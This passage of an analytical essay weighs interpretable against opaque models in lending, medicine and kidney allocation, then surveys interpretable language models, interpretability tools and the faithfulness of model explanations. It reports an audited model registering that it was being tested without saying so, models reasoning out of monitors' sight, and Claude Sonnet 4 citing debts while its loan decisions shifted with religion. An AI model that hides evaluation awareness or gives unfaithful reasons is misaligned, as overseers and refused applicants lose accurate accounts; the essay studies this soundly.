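The set of models that perform about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can turn out differently. One borrower loses a job and another doesn't, and no model can predict this from their credit histories. A very flexible model will fit chance patterns in the training data that don't recur. Analysts notice this in testing and restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues use this mechanism in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) to explain why simple models so often do well in lending, healthcare and criminal justice.

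The theory has limits. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large set as a guarantee that simpler accurate models exist only "under suitable assumptions", and an analyst usually can't measure the whole set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a rough check, which is to run several very different algorithms and see whether they perform alike. Finding the simple model can also be hard. One approach is to minimise

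(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin admits that such searches can take a lot of computing and expert time, but considers a flawed decision about someone's liberty much worse.

The choice of ε is partly a moral one. A lender may call two models equally accurate if their error rates differ by half a percentage point, but over a million applications that difference means 5,000 more wrong decisions. The theory can show that a readable model lies within ε of the best one, but someone still has to decide how large an ε the people affected should accept.

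### A seizure score and a credit competition

One of two examples in Rudin's statement for the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, is 2HELPS2B, which her laboratory developed with a group of neurologists to estimate a critically ill patient's risk of a seizure. Neurologists identify certain features in measurements of the patient's brain, add up the points for them and look up the total in a table of risks. Rudin states that the score is as accurate as any opaque model anyone could build from the same data, but she gives no figures in the statement and is describing her own laboratory's work. The neurologists also do the difficult part themselves, which is turning the measurements into the few named features that the score uses.

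Her other example comes with published results. In 2018, FICO and several partners ran a competition to predict who would default on a loan from 23 facts about their credit history. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, because they thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues later compared several kinds of model on FICO's data:

| Model | Correct predictions |
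|---|---:|
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |
| Single decision tree with seven end points | about 72% |

The first four figures vary by about two percentage points between test samples, so the additive model's lead means little. But a lender would have gained no accuracy by choosing the neural network. Whichever of these models it used, it would have misjudged about 26 to 28 of every 100 people. A computer found the seven-leaf decision tree in 8.1 seconds.

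These models reached similar accuracy but relied on their inputs to different degrees. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an external estimate of each person's risk, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18% and the additive model's by 1%. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same applicant and give different reasons, both of them true. This strengthens the applicant's claim to learn the rule, because the lender could have chosen another that was just as accurate. The lender can also look among equally accurate models for one that is easier to explain or treats groups more equally.

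### How large the gap was in 2026

The best evidence against Rudin comes from a more recent paper, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026). It compared models on 13 real data sets using AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In lending, AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four kinds of opaque model averaged 0.917, while an interpretable model that adds up one curve for each input scored 0.900.

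If a lender had one loan left and two applicants, one of whom would default, these scores imply that it would choose the defaulter 83 times in 1,000 with the opaque models and 100 times with the interpretable one. The effect on ordinary decisions depends on the pass mark, because swapping two applicants in the ranking does not change either decision if both pass or both fail.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results are some evidence against Rudin's argument but do not settle the debate. They attribute the remaining gap to their interpretable model's inability to represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Other readable models can represent interactions. For example, a decision tree may use savings only if debts are high. An average AUC of 0.917 also suggests that many of the outcomes were fairly predictable, whereas Rudin's argument concerns noisy ones.

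*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab et al., 2026) compared ten models, including an interpretable model that accounts for interactions between pairs of inputs. The models used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify those who had had a heart attack. The interpretable model's AUC was 0.8430, only 0.001 below the best opaque model's. The choice of inputs affected accuracy much more. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.89, but their data included chest scans and diagnoses of heart disease, which often follow a heart attack and so can't help a screening programme find people at risk. Removing these two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

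Being able to read the model also helped Bin Tareaf and colleagues study a fault. With a single cut-off, the model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers could see that sex affected the score partly through its interactions with age, general health and smoking. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, even for an opaque model, so narrowing the gap didn't require a readable model. The study used self-reported past heart attacks, so it can't show how well any of the models would predict future ones.

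Readability did reduce accuracy in kidney allocation. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient, many of them because they deteriorated while coordinators offered them down the waiting list. Coordinators can offer a kidney out of sequence to save it, but this passes over people nearer the top. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system to recommend when to do so. It estimates the probability p that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The expected loss is 1 − p if the kidney stays in sequence and βp if it is moved, where β is the harm of passing people over needlessly relative to the harm of risking a wasted kidney. Keeping it in sequence is better when p is at least 1/(1 + β). They set β at 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds.

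Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, each give a range for p. A model recommends an action only if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If only one model recommends an action, or both recommend the same one, the system follows the recommendation. Otherwise it defers the case to a person or a more complex model. In testing, the interpretable models decided 93.5% of 21,574 kidney cases, and XGBoost, an opaque model, decided the rest.

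The combined system was right in 80.2% of cases and XGBoost alone in 81.5%, a difference of roughly 300 mistakes. The combined system's average decision cost was also 9.1% higher. Of 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste, it flagged 1,920 for faster placement, while XGBoost flagged 2,079. Some of the 159 extra kidneys, though not all, might have found a recipient, and a patient who missed one would have a serious complaint.

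The two readable models recommended the same action for 79.4% of kidneys, and their accuracy on these was 84.9%, compared with 85.3% for XGBoost. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model was confident enough to recommend anything. If the system deferred those to XGBoost as well, its cost would be about 3% higher than that of XGBoost alone. More than a fifth of the decisions would then be opaque unless people made them, and nobody tested how well people would do.

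These scores measure how well a system predicts what happened to past kidneys, and past practice may have been wrong. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could use an AI agent to compare 113 of them with medical research. The agent proposed reversing eight, including one that moved good kidneys out of sequence when the donor's blood showed signs of acute kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well. Doctors have not yet checked these proposals, but more testing on the same records would not reveal the kind of fault they point to, which is also the kind found in the asthma rule.

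Rudin proposes banning opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable one. The ban is easy to defend for the FICO data, where it would sacrifice no accuracy. For the kidney data, her proposal would permit XGBoost if its small lead is real and no interpretable model can match it. The proposal therefore does not depend on the moral claim that transparency is worth a loss of accuracy. Pollack and colleagues do think that being able to inspect a model's rules is worth the loss.

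### Whether people understand the readable models

A model that researchers call interpretable may still confuse the people who use it. For *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues surveyed two groups of 168 people in 2022. One group worked in education and saw models that predict which students will fail, while the other worked in property and saw models that identify expensive houses for tax inspectors. Each participant saw one opaque model and either a decision tree or a linear formula, and tried to predict each model's output and name its most important input.

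On average, participants did about as well with the opaque models as with the interpretable ones, and they rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many assumed that the first question in a decision tree was the most important, which it often wasn't. Bell and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hindered participants, because the opaque models gave them less to read.

The result is a reason to doubt that sending applicants a diagram is enough to fulfill the duty. But participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and some misunderstood the question about the most important input. The surveys also didn't test whether people could find mistakes, which is different from guessing an output. An adviser with a scorecard and an hour can check, for example, whether the lender counted a paid-off car loan.

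Bell and colleagues also found that the size of the trade-off depends on the measure. In overall accuracy, the best opaque and interpretable models were within about one percentage point of each other. But inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so the more important measure was the share of houses in the model's top-ranked quarter that were really expensive. That share was about 85% for the best opaque model and 78% for the best interpretable one. With 1,000 houses and 250 visits, the opaque model would produce about 17 more useful inspections.

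A short formula is still hard to understand if its inputs are unclear. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) imagine a loan refusal that cites an income below 40,000 and a "character" that is too low. The applicant can check the first reason but can't do much with the second. They had people rate how well they understood each input, took the ten most useful for prediction and kept the five clearest. Their models still predicted well. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) also kept accuracy high while favouring clear inputs, but the study measured which explanations people felt they understood better, not whether they did.

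### What carries over to language models

Rudin's argument depends on inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age, income or the number of late payments. The words in a letter depend on one another for their meaning, so a scorecard that gave points for "hospital" would treat a nurse and a patient alike. Rudin lists language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models. She also argues that noise matters less in most language tasks, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the answer is not a matter of chance. The FICO result therefore doesn't show that a readable model could replace a language model, and whether anyone can build an interpretable language model is a separate question.

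Judging a mortgage application that includes a letter involves two tasks. The first is to understand the letter, for example that the applicant left work to care for a dying parent. This is a language task, which complex models do well. The second is to predict from this whether the applicant will repay. That prediction is noisy, and simple models are often good enough for it. A lender can separate the two tasks in a hybrid design, where a language model reads the letter and records named features, such as twelve months out of work, caring for a relative as the reason, and six months in the current job. A scorecard then combines these features with the debt ratio and payment history to make the decision.

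The lender can give the applicant the completed form and the points for each line. If the form lists dismissal as the reason for the year out of work, the applicant can point to the sentence about the parent, and a loan officer can correct the entry and recalculate the score. Neither needs to know why the language model made the mistake. To make checking easier, the lender can require the model to quote the passage behind each entry, and can have an officer confirm that the quotation is in the letter.

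How the model reads the letters remains opaque. If it fills in ten features and gets each right 98% of the time, with independent errors, about 18% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Some mistakes may also follow a pattern, for instance if the model misreads letters in non-standard English more often. The lender would have to test for this by rewording letters without changing the facts.

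Vague features make the decision opaque again. If the language model has to rate "reliability" from one to ten on the form, and that rating has a large weight in the scorecard, the language model is in effect making the decision. The applicant can follow the arithmetic but learns only that their reliability was rated four. The design is transparent only if each entry is a fact that someone can check against the letter.

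A form that asks for checkable facts will also leave things out. If it has no line for a signed offer of a job that starts next month, the scorecard can't take the offer into account, although a language model reading the whole file might. The hospital panel's score sheet had the same problem. The lender can estimate how much accuracy is lost by running both designs on old applications from people who received loans and comparing the predictions with what those borrowers repaid. It could also send letters that don't fit the form to a loan officer, who would have to give reasons for the decision.

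## Whether transparency costs capability in language models

In the hybrid design, a scorecard makes the decision, but an opaque language model still reads the letters. An interpretable language model would make that step transparent too. Researchers have trained language models designed to be interpretable and measured how this affects their capability.

The factual claim that transparency reduces a language model's capability has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a readable model trails an opaque one by a fixed amount, however much computing power both receive. In the stronger form, the gap grows as the technology improves. A lender could probably accept a fixed gap, but a growing one would eventually force it to choose between a readable model and a good one. It is also possible that transparency does not reduce capability at all.

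Researchers usually compare language models by their loss on text. If a model gave probability p to the word that came next, its loss for that word is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 80% gives 0.22. Loss falls as developers use more compute (calculations) in training.

### Removing most of the connections

A weight sets how strongly one number inside a model affects another, and a neuron computes one of these numbers. In an ordinary, dense model, nearly all the weights are in use, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, which discourages training from spreading one idea over many neurons.

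The researchers trained the models on Python code in nearly the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting all the weights slightly. After each adjustment, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They started with every weight in use and kept a smaller share as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

To study how a model performs specific tasks, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple ones that required it to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they used an automated search to find the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They switched off the other components by fixing each one at its average value over the training text, so that it carried no information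 about the code at hand. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its components, and treated smaller circuits as more interpretable.

One task is to close a piece of text in quotation marks. Python accepts single or double marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

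1. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the quotation began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later component, an attention head, uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the second number to the current position. A positive value makes a double mark more probable, and a negative value makes a single one more probable.

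Gao and colleagues found that their models could still do the tasks with everything outside the circuit switched off, but did badly with only the circuit switched off.

Reading a circuit can also expose a fault, as reading the pneumonia model exposed the asthma rule. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that stray brackets in a comment would inflate it. Both kinds of input caused the model to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose workings nobody had read.

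Closing a quotation is a much simpler task than judging a loan applicant's letter about a year out of work. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. The main components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the model, so it would be hard to trace for anyone who didn't already know which task to look for. A lender tracing a judgement about a letter would have no two-step answer in mind to check against.

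### What the missing connections cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss, and the circuits in the sparse one were roughly 16 times smaller. This suggests that a model can be made more transparent without predicting text less accurately, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run.

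In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Scale can ease this trade-off. When the researchers made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the circuits and the loss improved, because training had more places to put the same number of connections. However, the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and Qwen3-4B, the small model used in the mortgage study, has about four billion parameters.

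They think models of this kind will probably never match the best systems. They hope instead to bring these models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and then look for the same patterns in ordinary models. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, in which case more compute wouldn't help.

A thousandfold increase in computing costs is sometimes tolerable. If an ordinary model can assess a mortgage application for one cent of computing, an equally capable sparse model would cost between $1 and $10, which is trivial compared with the other expenses of a mortgage. Training is the greater obstacle. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and it might still not be readable.

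Finding a small circuit for one task also does not show what the same weights do in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights across the whole range of text a model handles. They removed a weight, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short description of those places. For one weight, the places clustered around words of speech such as "called" and "shouted". They then restored the weight only where the description applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it near words of speech leaves a rise of 0.002. The description then accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. A description passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the result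 held on new text.

In the strictest version of this test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Those two models were trained on different kinds of text, so a fairer comparison is between a sparse and a dense model of the same design, both trained on simple stories. Their rates were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no description that passed, and a passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

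### An output that is a sum of concepts

The company Guide Labs takes a less ambitious approach, leaving most of the model opaque and making the last step readable. It announced its eight-billion-parameter model in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and described the design and tests in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

Just before a language model produces its output, it has condensed what it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Steerling splits this list into a sum:

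hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known concepts are 33,732 topics that Guide Labs named before training. An automated system tagged the training text with them. The roughly 101,000 discovered concepts emerged during training and have no names. The residual is whatever is left over. The last step only multiplies and adds, so anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to the score of each possible next word.

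Suppose, with invented numbers and only four parts, that the model is about to write either "refuse" or "approve":

| Part | Score for "refuse" | Score for "approve" | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known concept: missed payments | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Known concept: steady work | −0.7 | +1.2 | −1.9 |
| Discovered concept 512 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Residual | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

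Each concept contributes its strength in this file multiplied by a fixed number for that concept and word. If "missed payments" has a strength of 0.5 and its number for "refuse" is 2.0, it contributes 1.0. With only two possible words, a lead of 1.0 gives "refuse" a probability of about 73%. If an engineer deleted discovered concept 512 and changed nothing else, "approve" would lead by 0.2 and the probability of refusal would fall to 45%. The named concepts favour approval, so the refusal depends on this unnamed concept.

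Steerling's training also gives researchers a more trustworthy estimate of how much a word in a file affected the output. They often measure this by removing the word and seeing what changes, but an ordinary model isn't trained on text with missing words and may react oddly. Steerling was trained to fill in blanks, so a file with a blank in place of "hospital" is an ordinary input for it.

### Whether the gap stays the same

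Guide Labs trained models of several sizes with and without the concept layer, using two designs, one that writes a token at a time, like most language models, and one that fills in blanks. It concludes that the concepts impose a small, fixed offset across a thousandfold range of compute, and that its measures of interpretability improve as models grow.

The direct comparison covers a much smaller range than that. The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ calculations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two groups overlap only over a tenfold range. The larger claim depends on including Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² calculations and has no counterpart without concepts.

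The gap in loss between the readable and opaque models narrows with scale because loss falls faster in the readable ones. In the token-by-token design, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. In the other design, the figures were 11% and 15%. Guide Labs attributes the difference to the concept layer's shrinking share of the parameters. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but 4% in Steerling. This explanation is more believable than a literal extrapolation of the trends, in which the readable models would eventually overtake the opaque ones. Once the layer's share is small, its decline no longer gives a reason to expect the gap to keep narrowing.

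This is decent evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, at least for small models. It is weak evidence about large ones, because the curves that Guide Labs fitted to its small models give different predictions for larger models. One curve predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling and another predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72.

Guide Labs also compares Steerling with six opaque models of similar size, each of which, it states, used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The scores are percentages:

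| Model | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |

Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling scores within about 10% of its rivals' average, but the four models that beat it lead by 8 to 16 points. The gap is wider on MMLU, the benchmark closest to sensitive uses because it includes questions on law and medicine.

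The table can't show how much of this the concepts caused, because the rivals had more compute and different training data. Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to the concepts. It blanked out too many words late in training and included too little maths and code, and it needed another round of training to repair the damage. A fair test would compare Steerling with an opaque eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same text in the same way. The company has an interest in the answer, but it has released Steerling's parameters, so others can check many of its claims. All six rivals are small models released between 2023 and early 2025, so even a tie with the best of them would leave Steerling far behind current systems.

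### Why the concepts cost so little

The concept layer constrains the model less than it seems to. Guide Labs defines the residual as the hidden state minus the concepts, so adding the concepts and the residual always gives the original hidden state. If one number in the hidden state is 10 and the concepts account for 8.8, the residual supplies the other 1.2. If the layer had given "missed payments" half the strength in the loan example, the residual would have made up the difference, and the model would have written the same word with the same probability.

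A commenter in *Steerling-8B*, a forum discussion of the release, suspected that the named concepts might not really drive the model's decisions. This is partly right. The concepts divide the hidden state exactly, but the output doesn't depend on that division unless someone edits one part and holds the rest fixed. Such edits work to some extent. When Guide Labs strengthened a chosen concept, a language model rated the concept's presence in the resulting text at 1.25 out of 2 on average, compared with 0.03 for unedited text from an earlier version. Many of the concepts therefore correspond to something real in the model, even though it could have produced its answer without naming them.

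Guide Labs randomly suppresses the residual during training to make the model rely on its concepts. By the company's measure, the concepts account for about 88% of the finished model's output. That figure includes both named and discovered concepts, so the share a person can read is smaller.

Guide Labs also trained smaller models without the residual, so that all output had to come from the concepts. These models did clearly worse. Their accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible of four continuations, levelled off at around 31%, compared with 36% for models with the residual and 25% for guessing. The company kept the residual. Its February announcement had reported that removing the residual from the finished Steerling made little difference on several tests, so the loss may be smaller for a model trained with one. Still, the training experiment is the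 most direct evidence of a trade-off in the project, because it compares otherwise similar models and changes only how much of the output must come from the concepts.

### Topics are not reasons

Even if the residual were zero and every concept had a name, the mortgage applicant would still not have a reason for the refusal. In an example from Guide Labs, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the answer's subject and style, but they don't include the point that the savings could be lost if the company fails. Similarly, a file that reports three missed payments and a file that reports none are both about missed payments, and an applicant needs to know which kind of file the model processed theirs as.

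The strength of each concept also comes from the opaque part of the model. The arithmetic might show that "career break" counted against the applicant, but not what in the letter made the concept strong. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

A concept's name may be misleading too. Guide Labs warns that a concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender. If "career break" did so, a bank could publish accurate arithmetic and unknowingly hide sex discrimination behind a neutral label. The checks on labels so far are modest. Eight people looked at the characteristic words of 34 concepts and rated Guide Labs' labels 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. This tests whether a label suits a list of words, not what the trained model does with the concept. To check the trained model,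 Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each label matched the words that the concept makes more probable. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, so a concept could easily carry information that its label doesn't cover.

The February announcement also described tracing an output to the training data that "drove" it, but the later technical report says only that Steerling retrieves passages similar to its output. Those passages may not have influenced the output.

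### Studying finished models

Instead of building a readable model, researchers can study an opaque one after training. This doesn't reduce capability, because the model isn't changed, but its benefits are less certain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and doubt whether current methods are enough to deal with the most serious safety failures.

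Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable.

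*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to put a language model's internal activity into words. The method uses two copies of the model. One turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a description in words, and the other rebuilds the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about them. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output.

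The method can also reveal facts about a user that the text only implies, such as gender or occupation. A lender could use it to check whether a model had inferred an applicant's sex from a letter that never mentions it. Finding that it had would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that sex affected the decision, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use. The lender would still have to change that information, in the letter or inside the model, and see whether the recommendation changed. The descriptions may also be wrong, because training rewards accurate rebuilding of the numbers rather than truth, and a description that contains a false statement can still help with the rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods.

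Other tools have weaknesses too. Sparse autoencoders, a popular kind, break a model's internal numbers into features that each seem to mean something. Guide Labs, which has a commercial reason to criticise such methods, cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which retraining from a different random start produced different features. If two audits of the same refusal listed different features, the applicant wouldn't know which list to contest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. The earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, including some noisy enough to spoil the result. The new version mostly discards the noisy positions.

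Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that catches half of a model's misbehaviour is still worth having, since other safeguards may catch some of the rest. The standard for explaining a decision to someone is higher in one respect, because an applicant usually gets only one explanation and has nothing to fall back on if it is wrong.

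These tools are becoming more necessary as models improve, because people can learn less about the newest models by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### No cost, a fixed cost or a growing one

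The evidence suggests that making language models transparent reduces their capability or requires more compute, and that the penalty depends on how much of the model has to be readable. The penalty is small for a layer that explains only the model's last step, and may not explain all of it. It showed no sign of growing with scale, but models with and without such a layer have been compared only over a narrow range. Guide Labs' models did worse when everything had to pass through concepts. Sparse models, which people can read down to their individual connections, need at least 100 times the compute. Nobody knows whether that penalty would grow with scale, because the method hasn't yet worked on models big enough to tell.

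In practice, an institution that insisted on readable internals would give up more capability every year, because the best opaque models keep improving and the largest readable ones are still at the level of small models from a few years ago. This widening gap doesn't prove that readability itself holds models back, because developers have put far more money and effort into opaque models, whereas Guide Labs did most of Steerling's training in three weeks on 320 chips.

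A specially trained Qwen3-4B outperformed GPT-5 on mortgage decisions, which shows that a lender doesn't need the best model. If understanding applicants' letters is a similarly narrow task, a readable model much less capable than the leading ones might do it adequately, and the loss of capability would be tolerable.

A bigger problem is that the lender would gain so little in return. For language models, the fourth premise of the argument for transparency, that available methods supply the reasons, is weaker than the third. Steerling can give an applicant a list of topics with exact numbers. To turn these into reasons, the lender would have to replace the topics with facts that someone can check against the letter, and remove the residual and the unnamed concepts so that nothing else could affect the decision. The lender would then have rebuilt the form and the scorecard, and would lose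 whatever information the form leaves out.

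## Whether a language model's own explanations can be believed

Reading a language model's internals is expensive and gives a refused applicant little to use, so a lender may prefer to ask the model why it recommended refusal and put the answer in the applicant's letter. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the easy path to interpretability that language models seem to offer. It costs almost nothing, and the model will write in any tone the lender likes, but the answer may not be true.

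### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful to what determined the output. A language model has learned from text what a good reason for refusing a mortgage looks like, so it can give one whether or not that reason affected its recommendation.

Admoni and colleagues ranked the words of a question by how much they estimated each contributed to a model's answer, did the same for the model's explanation, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. They had a small Llama model explain each of its answers five times. On one set of questions, the correlation averaged 0.32 for the closest match among the five explanations and 0.05 for the worst, so explanations of the same answer can draw on quite different parts of the question. Explanations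 of correct answers matched no better than those of wrong ones.

Readers can't see this difference. Admoni and colleagues also trained models to give better-matched explanations, then asked three people to rate the plausibility of 80 explanations from before and after the training. The average ratings were 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3. The study was small, but it suggests that a loan officer who finds a letter sensible has learned very little about whether it is faithful.

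Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to check its explanations against, so they change the input and see how the output changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Since nothing else in the input changed, that word must have changed the answer, and a faithful explanation of the second answer has to mention it.

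### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this idea to look for factors that influence decisions about people without appearing in the model's written reasoning. Their method is automatic and works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. It doesn't see any decisions.
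2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. Another model discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision flipped. If the factor has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common.

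They call a factor an unverbalized bias if the flips go significantly more often in one direction than the other and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the flipped cases. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating a fact from the file does not.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The seven tested models screened 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

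Two loan applications for a fictional Miguel Garcia were identical except for a sentence about his religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning for the rejection treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by his creditworthiness. Neither explanation cited religion, and a lender could have sent either one to a customer without anyone noticing a problem.

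A single pair is weak evidence, because the model was given each version only once and its decision might have varied even on the same application. The results across all 2,500 applications are much better evidence. Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Suppose it approved only the minority-religion version in 150 pairs and only the other version in 57. The difference of 93 is 3.7% of 2,500, but 207 decisions flipped. A small average effect can therefore hide a larger number of flipped decisions, though some of those flips would be due to chance.

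The other unstated factors in lending had effects of a similar size:

| Applicants favoured | Models affected | Extra approvals per 100 applications |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| People with better English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| People who write formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religious minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

In hiring and admissions, the effects ranged from about 2.6 to 6 points. The smaller figures are uncertain, since a third of all the effects had a 95% confidence interval that included zero. But the rows on language lend some support to the worry that a lender's model might mark an applicant down for a clumsily worded letter and then cite the applicant's debts as the reason.

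Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and leave others to judge whether the shift is unfair. A model that favours job candidates who can program may be biased in this sense and still be right to favour them. Religion, however, has no bearing on whether someone will repay a loan. The model favoured minorities, but that doesn't help an applicant from the majority whom it refused because of religion.

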